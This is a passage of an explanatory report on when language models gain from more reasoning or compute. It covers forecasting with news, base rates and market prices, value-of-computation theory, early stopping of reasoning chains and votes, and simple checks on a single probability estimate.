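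News sometimes made forecasts worse. Asked whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would be above 6,050 on 13 June, a model without news gave 34%, reasoning that the index would struggle to pass 6,000 in the few days left. After reading about record highs and optimistic analysts, it gave 54%, and the index did not get there. In another case, a model changed a confident and correct "no" to "yes" after reading headlines that tariffs on China were "likely" to rise to 150%. A third question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, the model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme, but it changed its answer after reading news snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

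In terms of Bayes' rule, the models gave the snippets too large a likelihood ratio. Reports of record highs appear before most rises but also before many falls, so they should hardly change the odds. The trucking articles were off topic, so their likelihood ratio was about 1. Ye and colleagues' agents probably gained more from the news because they could open full articles and search again when the first results were poor.

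### Base rates and market prices as priors

Sometimes the best available evidence is a single number that already summarises the rest, such as a base rate (how often similar events have happened before). Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, compared several ways of forecasting ForecastBench questions. For questions about economic and other data series, the simplest method counted how often the series had risen over past periods of the same length, then adjusted the result slightly towards 50%. Other methods combined search results or imitated a system of several agents. A router chose among the methods based on features such as the amount of history and whether a market price was available.

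Over 16 sets of questions from 2025, the router had an average Brier score of 0.1839 (lower is better), compared with 0.1841 for the base-rate method and 0.2054 for the method that imitates several agents. The router's lead over the base-rate method could be due to chance. The best method depended on the kind of question. On 196 questions about American economic data, the base-rate method did better than the multi-agent imitation, scoring 0.2292 against 0.2564. On 70 Polymarket questions, the multi-agent imitation, which relied more on market prices where they existed, did better, scoring 0.0167 against 0.0209.

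Every method in Wang's experiments, including those that imitate agents, was a deterministic program, and no language model reasoned about the questions. The results show which kind of evidence deserves the most weight on which questions, but not when a language model should think longer.

A market price can be an even stronger prior, because it combines the information of everyone who trades. Alur and colleagues gave their system the prices on 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets:

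| | No price in the prompt | Price in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Without search, adding the price to the prompt gave 42% of the improvement that search did, because the price already reflected much of the news. But the model with the price but no search did worse than the price alone.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions, for which the prompt includes a market price. On the benchmark's index of 0 to 100, always answering 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.93. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is somewhat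 harsher than one with copying, because the benchmark uses a market price ten days newer than the one in the prompt.

If a market price is calibrated, a forecaster who moves away from it by d without new information worsens the expected Brier score by d². For example, moving from 90% to 80% adds 0.01. A model that has the price and no other evidence should repeat it, because further reasoning can only move its forecast away from the price. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where there is little left to gain.

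Research can add information even when a market price is available. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average that gave the system a third of the weight scored 0.106, so the system had information that the price lacked. On share-price questions, Cao and colleagues' system scored 0.0950 and Polymarket 0.1265. All 12 of Ye and colleagues' models trailed the market, possibly because the study kept only events with steady trading, whose prices should be more accurate.

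### Uncertainty that no forecaster can remove

Part of every forecast's error comes from the unpredictability of the event, which more thinking can't remove. A single outcome doesn't show how much of an error was avoidable. Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 questions that an earlier model had found difficult. On 45% of the questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Some of these were surely mistakes, but others may have been sound forecasts of 20% for events that happened anyway.

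The gap in scores between two forecasters with access to the same documents is a minimum for the weaker one's avoidable error. On 1,367 of the questions, a system that combined several agents and applied other corrections scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for the best single agent. At least 0.011 of the single agent's error was therefore avoidable. The true amount may be much larger, because nobody knows the best possible score.

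Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives arguments for and against a low ceiling on forecasting accuracy. The argument for one cites a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on film revenues. If markets with money at stake gained so little, perhaps almost nothing remained to predict. The counterargument is that sport is a poor guide, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Sports markets beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04 Brier points, while professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus beat it by 0.13, mostly on geopolitics. Cao and colleagues' results also fit this argument, since both their system and the market scored about 0.25 on Polymarket's sports questions, no better than always forecasting 50%.

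The blog's author puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70%, and roughly estimates how much room for improvement remains. Suppose a market of skilled forecasters stands at 50% on an event that will happen. The best possible AI would on average give it 54% if the remaining gain resembles past improvements in method, and 62% if it resembles the gap between people and computers at chess. For calibrated forecasts, these figures correspond to Brier score improvements of 0.02 and 0.06 on such a question. The estimates rest on loose analogies, so they suggest little more than that the remaining room is probably neither zero nor enormous.

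In current comparisons, AI systems forecast about as well as human experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. However, the human forecasts date from July 2024, and the AI systems have kept improving since.

Metaculus compares professional forecasters and bots by having them answer new questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, where zero is a tie. A gap at least that large would be very common if the two teams were equally good (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals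 still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so adding weaker bots made the bot team's result worse.

The near-tie between the bots and the professionals is consistent with either view of the ceiling. If the bots have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, they should stay level with the professionals, but if they are still improving, they should move ahead after a season or two.

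## Deciding when to stop

Someone paying for a model's time can ask whether the next run will improve the estimate enough to justify its cost, even without knowing how accurate a forecast could be. Decision theorists have studied this question since the 1960s, and a few trial runs provide most of the numbers needed to apply their answer.

### The value of a computation

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in a decision, minus the value of the time and other resources it uses. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to James Matheson and I. J. Good, who each proposed it in 1968. A chess program, for instance, should examine the lines of play most likely to change its choice of move, and should move when no remaining line is worth the time. Russell and Wefald built an Othello program on this principle (*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using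 Rational Meta-Reasoning*, 1989). It soundly beat a conventional search program that judged positions in the same way, while examining far fewer of them.

Computation has value in this sense only if it might change what someone does. Suppose a contract costs $500 and pays $1,000 if an event happens. A buyer who thinks the event is 90% likely will buy the contract. More reasoning that could only move the estimate to 80% or 100% has no value to this buyer, who would buy either way.

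Hay and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information (the gain from learning the answer) divided by the cost of one computation. This bound applies only to the average. On an unlucky question, an ideal reasoner can use more computation than the decision was worth, because earlier computation can't be undone and the next step may still be worth taking.

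One simple rule is to look one step ahead and stop if the next computation is not worth the compute it uses. Hay and colleagues show that this rule tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes several steps. For example, a model may gain nothing from the next 1,000 tokens of a difficult proof but complete it within 10,000. Whenever the rule favours continuing, continuing is also the ideal choice, so the rule is more reliable for deciding to continue than for deciding to stop.

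### When one sample is enough

People often seem to decide after imagining only one or two possible outcomes. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and Done?* that this can be the best policy when each imagined outcome takes time. In their model, a person chooses between two options, and the first is right with probability p. Each imagined outcome, or sample, favours the first option with the same probability p, and the person picks the option that most samples favour.

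Extra samples help most when p is between 0.5 and 1 but not close to either. Near 1, one sample nearly always gives the answer, and near 0.5, no number of samples helps. At p = 0.7, the person is right 58% of the time with one sample, 61% with three and 70% with an unlimited number. The table averages over all values of p, treating each as equally likely.

| Samples | Right choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
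| 1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70.0% |
| 5 | 71.4% |
| Unlimited | 75.0% |

The first sample brings two thirds of the possible gain. Whether to take more depends on how long a sample takes compared with acting on the decision. When a wrong choice loses as much as a right one wins, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best if acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. Policies that stop once enough samples agree used nearly the same number of samples on average.

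That conclusion assumes another decision is always waiting, so time spent on this one delays the next. Someone with a single important question has reason to take more samples. The conclusion also assumes the samples come from the correct probabilities. A language model samples from its own probabilities, and if those are biased, extra samples help even less than the table implies.

### Putting a price on a change of estimate

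For calibrated estimates, the expected Brier gain from more thinking is the average squared change in the probability. Suppose the contract pays $1,000 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, its price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and the buyer buys whenever the price is below $1,000 times their estimated probability. On average, they earn $500 times their Brier score less than someone who knows the outcome, so more thinking raises their expected earnings by $500 times the expected Brier gain.

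| Typical change in the estimate | Expected Brier gain | Value on a $1,000 contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.0001 | $0.05 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | $0.20 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | $1.25 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | $5.00 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | $20.00 |

In the coding tests by Sun, Kwon and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.97 more per task at extra high effort than at low effort. The longer run pays for itself on a $1,000 contract only if it typically moves the estimate by more than 4.4 percentage points, or by more than 0.44 points on a $100,000 contract. An estimate of 99% has at most 0.0099 left to gain, which is worth $4.95 on the $1,000 contract, so an ideal reasoner would buy at most about five such runs on average.

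An easy way to measure the typical move is to run a few dozen similar questions at both effort settings and average the squared differences. Two runs at the same setting also differ, so the average squared difference between such pairs has to be subtracted. If the average is 0.0016 between settings and 0.0010 within one, the extra effort accounts for 0.0006, or about $0.30 on the $1,000 contract. This is an upper estimate if the longer runs are less well calibrated.

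### Stopping a single chain

*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) defines the payoff of stopping a chain of reasoning at a given point as 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty per token. If the penalty is 1/100,000 per token, another 5,000 tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points.

That chance is hard to estimate while the model is still reasoning. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes several early-exit methods. One of them, DEER, waits until the model writes a word such as "wait", which often marks a change of direction. It then prompts the model for a trial answer and measures the model's confidence in it. If the confidence is high enough, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, the model resumes reasoning from the turning point. Another method trains a probe on the model's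 activations at the end of each stretch of reasoning to predict whether the trial answer is right.

Confidence in a trial answer is a doubtful signal for stopping, because token probabilities are usually near 1 for wrong conclusions too. A probe of the model's internal layers may do better. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers have found information about an answer's correctness in particular layers of reasoning models. It also reports that reflection late in a chain mostly confirms the answer, which would explain why cutting it often does little harm.

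In *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), Caldarella, Talon and colleagues tested what happens after a reasoning chain first reaches the right answer. They cut each chain after every step and made the model answer immediately. They call reasoning after the first right answer verbose if the final answer is still right, and harmful if it is wrong. In the last column below, a question counts as solved if the forced answer was right at any step.

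| Model | Test | No reasoning | Full chain | Stopping at the first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

No system could reach the last column, because stopping at the first right answer requires knowing the right answer. The column measures a form of coverage, over the steps of one chain instead of separate samples. On GPQA, which has four options, a chain of more than 100 steps that wavers will often pass through the right letter by luck. Luck matters less on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers up to 999, but a forced answer can still be a guess that the model had no good reason to keep. The gap between the last two columns is therefore the most that any stopping rule could gain, and a real rule would gain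 much less.

On questions about images, Caldarella and colleagues also tried a stopping rule that needs no answer key. It ends the reasoning once the forced answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps.

| Rule | Accuracy | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 66.5% | 17.2 |
| Stop after 5 unchanged steps | 64.3% | 8.9 |
| Stop after 2 unchanged steps | 63.2% | 5.1 |

The stricter rule halved the reasoning and lowered accuracy by about two points. Caldarella and colleagues report that it also raised the rate of harmful reasoning from 10.1% to 18.4%, but the second figure is doubtful. Shortening a chain cannot add trial answers, so it cannot raise the share of questions on which a right answer appeared. That share was 76.6% for the full chains, but the figures for the stricter rule add up to 82.7%. It is safer to conclude that stability shows when a model has stopped changing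 its answer, and that stopping then saves tokens but does not preserve right answers.

In most of the 4,842 cases where a model abandoned a right answer, it drew a conclusion that did not follow or misread the image on a later look. Arithmetic errors were rarely the cause. One model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then switched its answer to herring, although it explained that herring would increase.

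Other researchers train the stopping decision. *Settle* (2026) teaches a model to end its reasoning once its answer is stable, rather than at the first right answer, which might be a fluke. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, train a small separate model to read the reasoning text and predict whether the agent would choose the same action if it stopped now as it would after reasoning in full. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, this cut Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning tokens by 42% with a similar success rate. Because the small model is trained to predict agreement with the full chain, the method would also keep the full chain's mistakes.

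Checking whether to stop also takes compute. A system that forces a trial answer after every step of a 125-step chain generates 125 extra answers. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that existing methods may overlook this extra compute and may not carry over to other models and tasks. Oh and Lee note that confidence and answer stability work better for some models than for others. Anyone adopting a published threshold should therefore test it again on their own model.

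### Stopping a vote

A user can stop sampling early without changing the result of a vote once the leading answer's margin is larger than the number of samples left, or equal to it if the leader would win a tie. For example, if a user plans ten samples and the count is 6 to 1 after seven, the runner-up would still lose 6 to 4 even if it received all three remaining votes.

Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, applied this rule to votes of 16 samples. It saved 28% of the samples on MMLU-Pro and 30% on a set of school-level word problems, and left every final answer unchanged. They also show how much it can save in long votes. If m is the gap between the probabilities of the two most common answers, the share of samples saved approaches

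$$\frac{m}{1+m}$$

When the top two answers have probabilities of 70% and 20%, the rule saves a third of the planned samples. At 40% and 35%, it saves under 5%. It can never save more than half, because even if every sample agrees, the leading answer needs half of the planned votes before no other answer can overtake it. Sampling one answer at a time is slower than drawing all 16 in parallel, so the rule saves money but increases the wait.

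Saving more samples requires accepting some risk that the full vote would have ended differently. *Adaptive-Consistency*, introduced in *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023), estimates after each sample how likely the leading answer is to stay ahead. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) gives the calculation. With v₁ votes for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up, the leader's true share of their combined votes has a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and the method stops when the probability that this share exceeds one half is high enough. At 3 to 0 the probability is 93.8%, and at 4 to 0 it is 96.9%, so a threshold of 95% ends a unanimous vote after four samples. Adaptive-Consistency used 3.3 times fewer samples than a fixed vote on average, and up to 7.9 times fewer. In Li and Li's tests, statistical rules of this kind changed between 1 and 22 of 1,200 final answers.

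Checking after every sample gives a lucky streak many chances to cross the threshold. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's Martingale Majority Certificate (2025) corrects for this, so its error rate holds however often the user checks. *BARS* (2026) gives a simplified version, which stops when the leader's margin, as a share of the t samples so far, exceeds

$$w_t=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\left(2\ln t+\ln\frac{\pi^2}{3\delta}\right)}{t}}$$

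Here δ is the accepted chance of ever certifying the wrong leader, and σ² is the estimated variance of the votes. The 2 ln t term corrects for checking repeatedly. If σ² is the variance of one sample's effect on the margin, a δ of 5% requires about 66 samples when the top two answers have probabilities of 70% and 20%. The vote usually settles on the right leader after about ten samples, and the rest are needed to keep the chance of a wrong certification within δ.

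The original certificate can also be stricter than a plurality vote requires. *CITE* (2026) points out that it certifies a majority, but the most common answer may clearly lead every rival with fewer than half of the samples. *CITE* certifies only that a chosen answer is the most common one.

These rules all predict the result of a larger vote without testing whether that result is correct. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* uses a somewhat better signal, which is agreement between an answer reasoned in words and one computed by a program. These two methods probably share fewer mistakes than two reasoning chains of the same kind, though a misreading of the question will still affect both.

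### Spreading a budget over many questions

A company that handles thousands of questions can also decide how much compute each one gets. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) scored each method by its chance of answering a question correctly, minus penalties for tokens and waiting time. They trained a small network to predict that chance from the question and the method, then chose the highest-scoring method for each question. The methods included voting and beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising.

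In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the adaptive system was more accurate than any fixed method that used the same amount of compute. With no penalty on tokens, it reached nearly 50% accuracy and took about 40 seconds per question. As the penalties rose, it moved most questions to methods that used less compute. An allocator with perfect predictions still did better, so the system missed part of the possible saving.

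A system should allocate compute by predicted gain, which can be small for both easy and very hard questions. Suppose 10,000 extra tokens would raise the chance of a right answer from 96% to 97% on one question, from 40% to 60% on a second, and not at all on a third, which asks for a birthday the model has never seen. The second question should get the tokens. A system that gave more compute to questions with a low chance of success would waste much of it on the birthday.

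The point at which returns level off also depends on how the system uses its compute. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), agents that explicitly decided which piece of work was worth doing next kept improving at budgets where ordinary agents had often levelled off. This held for three frontier models on four benchmarks. A flat curve for one agent may therefore reflect poor use of compute rather than a limit of the task.

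### Four checks on one estimate

These methods need many questions, many samples or access to the model's internal state. Someone with a single estimate, such as a 4% chance that a project will finish on time, can learn a good deal from four experiments that need little compute, each run in a fresh conversation.

To estimate how much averaging could help, one can have the model repeat its judgement ten times on the same documents, with no new searches. The variance between runs is the most that averaging can remove.

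One way to test whether more compute helps is to run the model several times at low and at high effort and compare the averages. The token counts matter too, since a higher setting sometimes produces hardly any more reasoning.

If one document seems to settle the question, removing it should change the model's estimate a lot. If the estimate hardly changes, the model was relying on something else, such as its prior or another document with the same content.

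One test is to add new evidence of roughly known strength and see whether the odds change by about the right factor. Another is to add a second copy of a document that is already there, which should not change the odds.

| Result | What it implies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns differ widely | The estimate is noisy | Average several runs |
| Higher effort moves the average by more than the noise | The question is compute-limited, or the reasoning is drifting | Read the longer chains for a new step, and continue only if there is one |
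| Effort changes nothing, removal moves the estimate far, and additions have the right effect | The evidence is decisive | Stop |
| Effort changes nothing, removal has little effect, and additions have the right effect | The estimate rests mostly on the prior | Search for facts |
| Neither removal nor additions have any effect | The model is ignoring the evidence or is stuck | Change the instruction about sources, or try another model |

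Suppose a town's swimming pool is closed for repairs, and in January a model has to estimate the probability that it will reopen by 1 March. The prompt includes a notice from the contractor that the new boiler will arrive on 20 March. The model answers 4%.

Ten reruns at low effort average 4.0% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and ten at high effort average 4.2%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.45 points, so the extra effort has made no visible difference. Removing the notice raises the estimate to 55%. That moves the odds from 0.042 to 1.22, so the model was treating the notice as about 29 times likelier if the pool will miss the date than if it won't.

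The tester then adds an invented article in which the council hires a temporary boiler. If such an article is ten times more likely when the pool will reopen on time than when it won't, the odds should rise to 0.42 and the probability to 29%. The model gives 27%. Adding a second copy of the contractor's notice instead leaves the estimate at 4%.

This is the pattern of decisive evidence, so more reasoning would be a waste, but a real search might not be. If a search has a 5% chance of finding news like the invented article, the expected Brier gain is about 0.0034, which is worth $1.70 on the $1,000 contract. Averaging more runs on the same documents would be worth at most $0.05.

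The checks can miss a mistake that every run makes. Suppose the notice was left over from a repair two years ago, and every run overlooks the year printed at the top. The 4% estimate would be wrong, but the reruns would still agree, higher effort would still change nothing, and the estimate would still respond to removed and added evidence in the right proportions. Someone could catch the mistake by opening the notice or asking the pool, because neither relies on the model's reading.

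When that is impossible, the model's record on similar questions is the best guide. If the model gave estimates near 4% for 100 past events and 12 of them happened, rather than about four, the user should raise its next such estimate, however many times the model repeats it.
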